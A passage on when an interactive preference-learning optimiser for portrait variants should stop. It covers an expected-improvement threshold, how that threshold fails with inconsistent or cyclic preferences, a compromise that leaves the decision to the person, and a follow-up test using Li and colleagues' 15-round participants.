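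The optimiser can also stop when no variant offers enough expected improvement to justify another round. Suppose the most promising new variant has an estimated utility 0.2 below the current best, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Its expected improvement is about 0.05, so the search ends if the developer requires at least 0.1 to run another round.

This rule works only as well as its model of the person. If someone's preferences among three portraits form a firm cycle, the expected improvement from switching between them shrinks towards zero, and the loop stops with whichever portrait happens to be ahead. The same improvement also produces a smaller estimated utility gap when a person's answers are less consistent, so the threshold may end the search too early for the people who probably need more rounds.

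Letting people decide when to stop avoids the problem of scale, but they may stop because they are tired or discouraged, or continue because they want to recover a lost favourite. A reasonable compromise would be to suggest stopping when expected improvement is low, show the current best next to the strongest earlier favourites, and let the person decide, up to a maximum number of rounds.

Li and colleagues' participants continued for all 15 rounds even after they had marked a result as satisfactory. Researchers could therefore show them their first satisfactory photograph and their last choice side by side, without labels, some days later. If participants chose the last photograph no more often than the first satisfactory one, they would have lost nothing by stopping when satisfied. A clear preference for the last would mean that people stop too early when they can decide when to stop.
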